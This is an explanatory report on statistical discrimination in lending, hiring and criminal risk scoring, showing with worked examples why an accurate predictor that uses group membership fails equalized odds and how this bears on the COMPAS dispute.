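# Accurate prediction from protected attributes: when it is profiling and why it conflicts with equalized odds

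## Predictions, protected groups and the charge of profiling

Banks, insurers, employers and courts use statistical predictions to make decisions about people. They use past outcomes for similar people to estimate, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will commit another crime. The recorded outcomes often differ by race, sex or other characteristics protected by discrimination law. A predictor designed only for accuracy will use those differences wherever they improve its predictions, and the people this disadvantages often call it profiling.

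Two loan applicants have the same income, debts and payment history but belong to different groups. In the lender's past data, 80% of borrowers from one group repaid, and 50% from the other. If the financial record omits something relevant to repayment that is more common in one group, then group membership still helps predict repayment after the lender has read the record, and the lender's best estimates for the two applicants will differ. May the lender approve one and refuse the other based on these statistics?

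In everyday speech, profiling means judging a person by what is statistically true of a group they belong to. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, the philosopher Hinsch (2022) imagines an ambitious young woman whom an employer expects to leave for family reasons, and has her make the usual protest, "Don't judge me by my group!" Merriam-Webster defines *profiling* neutrally as working out things about a person from known traits or tendencies, and more narrowly as suspecting or targeting someone because of observed characteristics or behavior, with racial profiling as the example.

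Economists call what the lender is considering statistical discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe it as explicitly using a protected attribute to best achieve an unprejudiced goal, as when a car insurer charges men more because their accident rate is higher. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, in which the decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. The lender here has no wish to avoid the group, and it would lose money by ignoring group membership.

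A similar case arose in Finland in July 2015, when the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, neither the company's files nor the credit register showed any payment defaults, and the company did not look into his income. It, instead, based his score on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. The scoring system gave men fewer points than women, because men default more often, and Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A Finnish tribunal ruled against the company in 2018. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary from Equinet, the European network of equality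 bodies, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and imposed a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

Svea Ekonomi is easier to criticize than the lender with two applicants because it used group statistics instead of the man's finances. A lender that considers the whole financial record as well as group membership can reply that it has overlooked nothing about the individual.

### Outcomes, scores and thresholds

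The outcome, Y, is the recorded fact that the lender wants to predict, with Y = 1 if a borrower repays and Y = 0 if the borrower defaults. The features, X, are what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and payment history. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race, sex or ethnicity, and the law or common morality restricts treating people differently based on it. With two groups, A is 0 or 1. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. In the example, the base rates are 80% and 50%.

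Lenders usually compute a score, R, from each applicant's features. The score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay, and lenders approve those whose score passes a threshold. The resulting prediction is Ŷ, where Ŷ = 1 means that the lender predicts repayment and, in this setting, approves the loan.

The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) studied American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the paper that proposed equalized odds. Lenders commonly require a score of at least 620 for a prime-rate loan. In the paper's data, from 2003, that cut-off corresponded to an 18% chance of default on some account, and so an 82% chance of no default. For a lender that breaks even at that cut-off, a bad loan costs 82/18, or about four and a half, times as much as missing a good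 one.

The true positive rate is the share of people who repay that were predicted to repay, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), where the vertical bar means "given that". The false positive rate is the share of people who default that were predicted to repay, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that many writers on credit treat default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Here repayment is the positive outcome, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

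The table gives invented counts for 1,000 applicants from each group. The score takes only two values, 0.9 and 0.4, to keep the arithmetic simple. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.82.

| | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would default | Group 0, would repay | Group 0, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9: approved | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Score 0.4: refused | 80 | 120 | 320 | 480 |
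| All applicants | 800 | 200 | 500 | 500 |

In group 1 the true positive rate is 720 out of 800, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. In group 0 the rates are 36% and 4%. Someone in group 0 who would repay is therefore less likely to get the loan than someone in group 1 who would default.

The middle row assumes knowledge of whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a lender cannot learn on its own because it never gave them a loan. Credit-bureau data ease the problem somewhat. The data that Hardt and colleagues used counted a person as in default if they went at least 90 days without paying a debt on any account, with any creditor, in the following 18 to 24 months.

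### Four criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria for a fair predictor. Four matter for the dispute about profiling, and the table contains enough information to test each one.

Demographic parity is the demand for equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The lender must approve the same share of applicants in each group, whatever the groups' repayment rates. In the table, it approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, so it does not meet this requirement.

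Equalized odds looks at people who turn out alike:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Both groups must have the same chance of approval among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Approval rates may still differ between the groups overall, but only because repayment rates differ. The lender also fails this test, because its approval rates differ between the groups both among people who would repay and among those who would default.

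Equal opportunity keeps the half of that condition that concerns people who would repay:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1)$$

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rates to match but lets the false positive rates differ. Hardt and colleagues propose it for cases where Y = 1 is an outcome that should earn a person some benefit. In lending, people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one in both groups. The lender's true positive rates of 90% and 36% are far from equal.

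Calibration within groups turns the conditional probability round, starting from the score and asking about the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=0) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=1) \quad \text{for every score } r$$

People with the same score must repay equally often, whichever group they come from. The lender meets this requirement. Of those who score 0.9, 90% repay in each group (720 of 800 and 180 of 200), and of those who score 0.4, 40% do (80 of 200 and 320 of 800). These rates also match the scores, which stricter versions of the definition require. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, a 2026 paper, uses a stricter version, which it calls group calibration.

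So one set of decisions satisfies calibration within groups and fails the other three criteria badly. The conflict between calibration within groups and equalized odds extends beyond these numbers. The textbook chapter proves that the two generally cannot both hold when base rates differ and the score predicts the outcome imperfectly.

Passing the calibration test doesn't give much assurance either. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to keep minority applicants from getting loans, so it scores everyone by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in the same neighborhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated within groups. But the bank can still turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighborhoods.

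These are still the standard criteria ten years after the 2016 paper, though their names vary. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists demographic parity as "independence", equalized odds as "separation" and the calibration condition as "sufficiency".

### Why equalized odds and not demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds largely because they thought demographic parity was a bad criterion, for two reasons they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others.

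Demographic parity does not guarantee fair treatment. Suppose a lender approves 500 people from each group, choosing carefully among applicants in group 1 and at random in group 0. The approval rates match, but about half of the group 0 borrowers will default, and many group 0 applicants who would have repaid are rejected. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has too little data on group 0 to tell good risks from bad ones. *Classification* describes a similar case, in which a company hires carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. In hindsight, the carelessly chosen group seems to have performed worse, and it acquires a bad track record.

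The other ground concerns the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y. In the example, a perfect lender approves the 800 people in group 1 and the 500 in group 0 who would repay. In both groups its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it violates demographic parity, because it approves 80% of group 1 and only 50% of group 0. To restore parity, the lender would have to refuse 300 good borrowers from group 1, lend to 300 people in group 0 who will default, or do some of both. Hardt and colleagues think a prediction that matches what happens can hardly count as discriminatory, and that a criterion that forbids it is flawed. Equalized odds, by contrast, gets easier to meet as prediction improves, so a lender can move toward it by collecting better information.

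This argument depends on treating the recorded outcome Y as the right measure of what people deserve, but the record can reflect past injustice. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that if police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offense, a model that predicts arrests perfectly would overstate offending by the group arrested more often. A perfect predictor of a distorted record satisfies equalized odds and reproduces the distortion. Hardt and colleagues accept this point and tell users to choose reliable outcomes. Some defenders of demographic parity instead believe that all groups have an equal claim to whatever is being allocated, so the perfect predictor gives them no reason to change their view.

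### The remark about profiling

In their 2016 paper, Hardt and colleagues discuss profiling by decision makers, such as lenders, who cannot predict outcomes perfectly. They describe a decision maker with two pieces of information about each applicant. One is a record of conduct, such as driving history or financial activity, which in their set-up is linked to the group only through the outcome. The other is a feature that mostly reveals the group, such as the languages spoken at home. A score that uses only the conduct record satisfies equalized odds. But because the groups have different base rates, a score that also uses the group, or the feature that reveals it, predicts better. The best such score, the statistically optimal predictor, has the lowest expected error given all the available information. It fails equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues write that it "in a sense seems to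 be 'profiling' based on A", where A is the protected attribute.

The hedging is wise because the remark joins two complaints, and one can apply without the other. A lender fails equalized odds when groups differ in how often people who would repay are refused, or in how often people who would default are approved. Profiling, as most people use the word, concerns what information went into the judgment of a person and why the decision maker used it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a much longer version of the 2018 paper, similarly divides the field's definitions of fairness into those that limit the disparities a decision produces and those that limit the effect of race, sex and the like on the decision.

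Anti-classification, as Corbett-Davies and Goel call it, requires that two people who match on every unprotected feature get the same decision. An attribute-blind predictor obeys this rule automatically because it never receives the protected attribute. It may still use proxies, which are features that help prediction because they reveal the attribute, and some researchers want a stricter rule that excludes those as well.

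COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does not take race as an input, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Yet in 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its errors are therefore open to serious complaint even though, proxies aside, there is little basis for objecting that it uses race.

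To equalize an existing score's error rates across protected groups, Hardt and colleagues let the lender set a different score threshold for each group and, where thresholds alone are not enough, decide some cases near the threshold at random. The lender then has to look up each applicant's group before deciding, and two people with the same score may get different answers because they belong to different groups.

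## Why the most accurate predictor uses group membership

A lender's best estimate of whether someone will repay is the share of similar people who do, where "similar" covers everything the lender knows. If it knows an applicant's features x and group a, that estimate is

$$r^*(x,a) = E[Y \mid X=x, A=a]$$

or the expected outcome for people with those features in that group. Since Y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, the expected outcome is simply the probability of repayment. Hardt and colleagues define the optimal score this way because no other score computed from x and a has a lower expected squared error.

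### What the attribute adds

Suppose the lender first scores people without the protected attribute, using r(x) = E[Y | X=x], and then starts using A as well. Its expected error cannot go up, because it could always ignore the new information and keep the old scores. The fall in expected squared error equals the average squared gap between the old scores and the new ones:

$$E[(Y-r(X))^2] - E[(Y-r^*(X,A))^2] = E[(r^*(X,A)-r(X))^2]$$

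The old error Y − r equals (Y − r\*) + (r\* − r). Squaring this sum gives a cross term that averages to zero, because Y equals r\* on average among people with the same features and group.

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if the two scores agree for practically everyone. For a yes-or-no outcome, this happens exactly when the outcome is independent of the attribute given the other features. In lending, that means people with the same record repay equally often in both groups.

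Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups have the same financial record, and 85% of those in group 1 and 70% of those in group 0 repay their loans. A lender that ignores the group gives them all a score of 77.5%. Using the group moves each score by 7.5 percentage points and reduces the expected squared error for these applicants by 0.075², from about 0.174 to 0.169. Even this small improvement can change lending decisions. A lender that breaks even at 82% would refuse everyone with this record if it ignored the group, but if it uses the group, it approves the people in group 1 and makes money on them. If the repayment rates were 95% and 88%, it would approve both groups either way, so using the group would improve the scores without changing any loan decisions.

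Group membership improves a lender's predictions only if applicants with the same record repay at different rates in different groups. That difference can be much smaller or larger than the difference in base rates. If repayment depends only on wealth and the lender knows everyone's wealth, group membership adds nothing, however far apart the base rates are. But group membership can help even when the base rates are the same. For example, a gap in employment may usually follow a dismissal in one group and the birth of a child in the other, and the most accurate predictor would then treat the gap differently for each group.

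The guarantee that extra information does no harm applies to the true probabilities, which Hardt and colleagues assume are known. A real lender has to estimate them. If it has only a few dozen past borrowers from one group, it may mistake chance for a pattern, and adding the attribute can make its predictions worse. This problem shrinks as the lender gets more data.

### A case with numbers

Hardt and colleagues put numbers on the situation behind their remark about profiling, which they call Scenario I. The record of conduct is X₂, and the feature that reveals the group is simply the group itself, A. Both A and Y take the values −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, which keeps the formulas short. Half of the applicants belong to each group, and the chance of each outcome is

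$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2ay)}$$

In group +1, 88% of people repay, and in group −1 only 12% do. Few real groups differ this much, but the large gap makes the effect easy to see.

The record equals the outcome plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Records are therefore centred on +1 for people who will repay and on −1 for people who will default, with considerable overlap. Among people with the same outcome, records have the same distribution in both groups.

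The lender can combine the two pieces of information with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. Before the lender looks at the record, the log-odds for someone in group a are 2a. The record adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is to come from a person who will repay than from one who will default. For two normal curves centred on +1 and −1, that is

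$$\frac{(x_2+1)^2-(x_2-1)^2}{2} = 2x_2$$

Adding the two terms gives

$$\log\frac{P(Y=+1 \mid a, x_2)}{P(Y=-1 \mid a, x_2)} = 2(a+x_2)$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lender should predict repayment when its probability is above one half, which happens when a + x₂ is above zero. The lender should therefore accept people in group +1 whose record is above −1, the average for defaulters, but accept people in group −1 only if their record is above +1, the average for repayers.

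Repayers and defaulters are equally likely to have a record of exactly 0, so this record doesn't help the lender tell them apart. The lender therefore relies on group membership, and gives a person with this record an 88% chance of repaying if they are in group +1 and a 12% chance if they are in group −1. Both estimates are correct in the sense that they match the share of people with this record in each group who repay.

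Two people from different groups get the same estimate only when their records offset the difference between the groups. For example, someone in group +1 with a record of −1 and someone in group −1 with a record of +1 each have an even chance. The combined score, a + x₂, is therefore calibrated within groups. Hardt and colleagues point out that such calibration is a sign that a score already uses all the information in the protected attribute.

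The lender has a strong reason to use the group. With the record alone, it predicts repayment for anyone whose record is above 0 and is right 84.1% of the time. With the group alone, it predicts that everyone in group +1 will repay and everyone in group −1 will default, and is right 88.1% of the time. With both, it is right 0.881 × 0.977 + 0.119 × 0.5 = 92.0% of the time, where 0.977 and 0.5 are its success rates for the common and the uncommon outcome in each group. If it stopped using the group, it would make about 16 mistakes per 100 applicants instead of 8.

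### Better records

The attribute helps this much only because the record is so noisy. If the noise has standard deviation σ instead of 1, the log-odds become 2a + 2x₂/σ², and the two cut-offs move from −1 and +1 to −σ² and +σ². The table shows the results for three levels of noise. The last column gives the share of applicants whose record falls between the two cut-offs, so that their group determines whether the lender accepts them.

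| Noise in the record (σ) | Accuracy, record alone | Accuracy, record and group | Applicants whose group decides the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.1% | 88.3% | 92.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 92.0% | 47.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 6.1% |

With the poorest record, the lender is barely more accurate than the 88.1% it gets from the group alone, and it decides more than nine cases in ten by group. Knowing the group adds only one percentage point of accuracy when the lender has the best record. A lender could move from the middle row to the bottom row by averaging four independent records of the same quality.

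As information improves, far fewer people have an unclear record, but group membership changes the prediction just as much for those who still do. At every noise level, someone with a record of exactly 0 has an 88% chance of repaying in one group and a 12% chance in the other.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists worked out much the same logic for hiring in the early 1970s. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The hotel's food would sometimes have been better, but the rule is rational if the hotel is usually worse and finding out about each restaurant would take too much time or money. Similarly, an employer who believes that black or female applicants are less qualified on average, and who cannot easily learn more about each one, uses race or sex in place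 of the missing information.

In Phelps's model the employer sees a test score, y, which equals the applicant's true skill, q, plus a random error, u. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best estimate as

$$\hat{q} = \gamma\, y + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{q}_a, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

where q̄ₐ is the average skill in the applicant's group. The estimate is a weighted average of the person's own score and the group's mean. The weight γ is the reliability of the test, which runs from 0 for a worthless test to 1 for a perfect one.

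Suppose the groups average 60 and 50, and two applicants, one from each, both score 70. If the test's reliability is 0.6, the employer's estimates are 66 and 62. If it is 0.9, they are 69 and 68. With a perfect test, both estimates would be 70, and knowing the applicants' groups would not improve them.

Group membership can improve a prediction even if the groups have the same average. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a second version of the model, in which the test is less reliable for one group, perhaps because of a language barrier between employers and applicants. Suppose both groups average 60, and the test's reliability is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Applicants who score 80 then get estimates of 76 and 70, and applicants who score 40 get 44 and 50. The lower reliability pulls the second group's estimates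 closer to the average, which hurts its best applicants and helps its weakest. Aigner and Cain thought this case was more realistic, since studies at the time had found that the SAT, the American college admission test, predicted black students' college grades less reliably than white students'.

Phelps contrasted his theory with the taste-based discrimination that Gary Becker had described in the 1950s. In Becker's theory, a worker's identity directly affects how much the employer gains from hiring them. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that identity has no such direct effect in most later theories. If employers could learn each applicant's exact skill, those who had used group membership only to estimate skill would stop using it, while those who disliked the group would still discriminate against it.

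Whether the first employer discriminates depends on which workers are compared. Aigner and Cain argue that there is no economic discrimination between groups in Phelps's model, because employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, and each group's average pay matches its average productivity. But they also compare workers of equal skill, which is the kind of comparison equalized odds makes. Among workers whose true skill is q, the average estimate is γq + (1 − γ)q̄ₐ, which depends on the group. In the example with a reliability of 0.6, equally skilled workers from the two groups get estimates that differ by 4 points on average.

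Phelps did not think a statistical motive excused discrimination, and he ended his paper by saying that it "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". Some economists have since called the practice "efficient discrimination" because it makes the best use of limited information. In the law review article *Statistical Discrimination*, Starr (2023) complains that economists and other technical experts rarely examine the moral assumptions behind such models.

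### Mistaken averages

The argument so far assumes that the employer's beliefs about the groups are correct. Aigner and Cain thought they usually would be in a competitive market, because an employer who overrates white workers will overpay them and lose business to competitors with better judgment. They conceded that competition doesn't correct the mistake if every employer makes it.

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to expect mistaken beliefs about groups to last. People tend to exaggerate whatever sets a group apart. For example, a larger share of people are old in Florida than in the rest of the United States, and someone may wrongly conclude that most Floridians are old. An employer may also know the average skill in a group but not realize that its more skilled members are the ones who apply. An employer who seldom hires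 from a group also gets little evidence that could correct a low opinion of it.

Bohren and colleagues reviewed the research on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis. Leaving out inaccurate beliefs can lead researchers to misidentify the cause of discrimination. If two groups are equally productive but employers treat them differently, a researcher who assumes that employers know the facts will conclude that they dislike one group, when they may be misinformed. The remedy also depends on the cause, because correct information can change a mistaken belief but may not change a dislike.

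A lender that uses a wrong group average isn't using the optimal score, so critics can object on grounds of accuracy alone. Fitting a model to past data doesn't rule out this mistake, because a lender that has refused nearly everyone in a group has few repayment records from that group.

### Averages that come true

A group average can also be accurate because employers act on it. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1973, and Fang and Moro set out his model. A firm pays r to find out whether a worker is skilled. If a share π of a group is skilled, the firm spends r/π on tests for every skilled worker it finds, and it takes that cost out of the wage. Skilled workers from a group with a low π therefore earn less, so fewer people in that group find it worthwhile to learn the skill, and π stays low. This can happen even if the two groups started with identical abilities and training costs.

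Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, apply the idea to promotions, assuming equal pay for the same job. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. The employer sees each worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker has trained. It gains from promoting a qualified worker and loses from promoting an unqualified one. By Bayes' rule, the lower the share of qualified workers the employer expects in a group, the higher the test result it should demand from that group.

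A simplified example with invented numbers shows how two different beliefs can both be right. The test has three possible results.

| | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained workers | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Untrained workers | 0% | 30% | 70% |

The employer gains as much from promoting a trained worker as it loses from promoting an untrained one, so it promotes anyone who is more likely than not to be trained. Training is a bigger burden for some workers than for others. In each group, 60% would train if doing so raised their chance of promotion by 70 percentage points, but only 20% would for a 30-point increase.

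Suppose employers expect 60% of group 1 to be trained. A worker from that group with an unclear result then has a 78% chance of being trained, and is promoted. Trained workers in group 1 are certain of promotion and untrained ones have a 30% chance, a difference of 70 points, so 60% of the group trains. Suppose employers expect only 20% of group 0 to be trained. A worker from that group with an unclear result then has a 37% chance of being trained, and is not promoted. Trained workers in group 0 have a 30% chance of promotion and untrained ones have none, a difference of 30 points, so 20% of the group trains.

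The employers are right about both groups, and an optimal predictor fitted to their data would give 78% and 37% to two workers, one from each group, with the same unclear result. More data would only confirm those figures. But the groups differ only because employers expect them to. If employers had the same expectations for both, group membership would predict nothing. Fang and Moro call this a coordination failure because, in Coate and Loury's model, both the employers and the disadvantaged workers would be better off if that group trained as much as the other. No worker can bring this about alone, because employers would still judge them by what the rest of the group does.

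Coate and Loury then ask whether the government could break the cycle by making employers promote both groups at the same rate, which amounts to demographic parity. In some circumstances it could, and employers would come to see the groups as equally capable. In others, employers still doubt one group and meet the requirement by lowering the standard for it. Workers in that group can expect promotion without training, so fewer of them train, which keeps the employers' low opinion of the group correct.

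## Why that predictor fails equalized odds

In Scenario I, the lender accepts people in group +1 whose record is above −1 and people in group −1 whose record is above +1. Repayers' records average +1 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off for group +1 is therefore two standard deviations below the repayers' average, and 97.7% of that group's repayers get a loan. The cut-off for group −1 is at the repayers' average, so half of that group's repayers are refused. Defaulters' records average −1, so half of the defaulters in group +1 get a loan, compared with 2.3% of those in group −1.

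The table shows what this means for 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Group +1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 881 | 119 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 861 (97.7%) | 60 (50%) |
| Would default | 119 | 881 |
| Would default and get a loan | 60 (50%) | 20 (2.3%) |

Equalized odds requires the same percentages in both columns. The lender fails badly, even though it is equally accurate in the two groups, with about 80 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in each. In group +1, about 60 of those mistakes are loans to people who default, while in group −1, about 60 are refusals of people who would have repaid.

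The lender can't meet equalized odds by moving the cut-off. Its combined score is a + x₂, so among people with the same outcome, scores in group +1 run 2 points higher than in group −1. With any single cut-off, the lender therefore approves a larger share of group +1, among both repayers and defaulters. Repayers in group −1 even have the same distribution of scores as defaulters in group +1, centred on 0, so they have the same chance of a loan at any cut-off.

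A lender that used only the record and accepted everyone above 0 would satisfy equalized odds. It would accept 84.1% of repayers and 15.9% of defaulters in each group, but it would make twice as many mistakes overall.

### The general conflict

The same thing happens in many other cases. The statistically optimal score is the share of similar people in the same group who repay, so it is always calibrated within groups, meaning that people with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their group. Equalized odds, applied to a score, instead requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group, both among people who repay and among people who don't.

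Bayes' rule shows why a score can rarely do both. Write pₐ for the base rate in group a. Among people in that group with score r, the odds of repayment are

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a)}{P(Y=0 \mid R=r, A=a)} = \frac{P(R=r \mid Y=1, A=a)}{P(R=r \mid Y=0, A=a)} \times \frac{p_a}{1-p_a}$$

Calibration within groups makes the left-hand side the same for both groups, and equalized odds makes the first fraction on the right the same. The last fraction must then be the same too, so the base rates are equal.

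The argument requires a score at which some people repay and others default, because otherwise the fractions are zero or infinite. Any score works if every combination of score and outcome can occur. If no score has both outcomes, the score predicts repayment perfectly. The conflict can therefore be avoided only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Equal base rates remove the obstacle, but the optimal score can still violate equalized odds. If the lender has poorer records for one group, its estimates for that group will cluster around the average, as with the less reliable hiring test. Repayers in that group will then tend to score lower than repayers in the other, and defaulters will tend to score higher.

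*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) repeats a proof from the textbook on fair machine learning. The proof also covers outcomes with more than two values. It draws the group, the score and the outcome as three points, with a line between any two that remain related once the third is known. Calibration rules out a line between group and outcome, and equalized odds rules out a line between group and score. The group therefore has no lines, so it must be unrelated to the outcome. This proof, too, assumes that every combination of values can occur.

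Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a stronger result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They replaced equalized odds with a weaker requirement, that repayers have the same average score in both groups and that defaulters do too. This requirement still conflicts with calibration unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. If scores are calibrated probabilities, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay. Any points that go to defaulters are therefore points that repayers lack. In the first table of this report, where scores are 0.9 or 0.4, the 200 defaulters in group 1 hold 120 points between them, an average of 0.6. The 800 repayers fall short of a perfect score of 1 by the same 120 points, an average of 0.15. In group 0 both totals are 210 points, and since there are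 500 people of each kind, both averages are 0.42. In general,

$$\text{average shortfall of repayers} = \frac{1-p_a}{p_a} \times \text{average score of defaulters}$$

In group 1, where the base rate is 80%, the repayers' average shortfall from a score of 1 is always a quarter of the defaulters' average score. In group 0, where the base rate is 50%, the two averages are always equal. The groups can match on both averages only if both are zero, which means that every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

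Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. This result holds whether a loan officer or an algorithm produces the scores, and whether or not the scores use group membership.

### Precision after the cut-off

These results concern scores, but applicants receive decisions. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found a similar conflict for decisions, involving precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV). Precision is the share of people predicted to have the outcome who do have it. For a lender, it is the share of approved borrowers who repay.

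If precision is 90%, there is one bad loan for every nine good ones. The number of good loans depends on how many people in the group would repay and on the true positive rate (TPR). Dividing the number of bad loans by the number of people who would default gives the false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Suppose a lender achieves a precision of 90% and a true positive rate of 90% in both groups. In the group with a base rate of 80%, the false positive rate is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 40%. In the group with a base rate of 50%, it is 1 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 10%. The lender can equalize the false positive rates only by letting precision or the true positive rate differ between the groups.

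Calibration within groups doesn't guarantee equal precision, as both Chouldechova and Hardt and colleagues point out. In Scenario I, the score a + x₂ is calibrated, but 94% of the people the lender accepts from group +1 repay, compared with 75% from group −1. People with the same score repay equally often, but accepted members of group +1 tend to have scores far above the cut-off, while accepted members of group −1 are often only just above it. Precision averages over everyone accepted in a group, so it is higher for group +1. Calibration does guarantee equal precision when the score has only two values, one on each side of the cut-off, as in the first table.

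### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became widely known through the 2016 argument over the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anyone above 4 ("medium" or "high" risk) as flagged. They then checked who was arrested for a new offense within two years.

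The tool predicts a bad outcome, so a false positive is a person it flagged who was not arrested again. The percentages in the table come from ProPublica's counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
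| Precision: arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Not arrested again, among those not flagged | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positive and false negative rates, both of which favoured white defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the last two rows were the right comparison. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about 60% for both races. Other critics of the article tested COMPAS for calibration, and it passed. Chouldechova confirmed that its scores were roughly calibrated and that precision was about equal at any cut-off of 4 or more.

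Both sides had their figures right, and the formula above explains how. Suppose COMPAS had a precision of 61% and flagged 65% of reoffenders for both races. With the base rates in the table, its false positive rates would still be 44% for black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Most of the gap ProPublica found would therefore remain even if the tool met Northpointe's standard exactly.

A mathematically unavoidable gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which flagged defendants get longer sentences. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the races equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months, black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not. If a flag instead brings help, such as support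 after release, the same gap favours black defendants.

Raising the cut-off above 4, which some critics called too low, doesn't remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as flags, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same number of prior crimes and the same later record. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because COMPAS relies on a questionnaire and the comparison held only a few facts constant. Other answers that help predict reoffending could account for some or all of the difference.

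*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data set raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates in the table are too high. The error also affects precision, which Northpointe's defence relied on, but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates. The disparity that ProPublica reported therefore remains after the correction.

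### Asking for less

If calibration and equalized odds cannot both hold in full, a lender might keep calibration and settle for part of equalized odds. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examined this compromise in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They kept the scores calibrated and equalized only one kind of error between the groups, measuring errors by average scores, as in the bookkeeping argument.

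They found that this is sometimes possible, but only by making predictions worse for the group whose repayment the lender predicts better. The lender picks some members of that group at random, ignores their records, and gives each of them the group's base rate as a score. The scores stay calibrated because the people picked are a random sample of the group. If 80% of the group repays, they each get a score of 80%, and about 80% of them repay.

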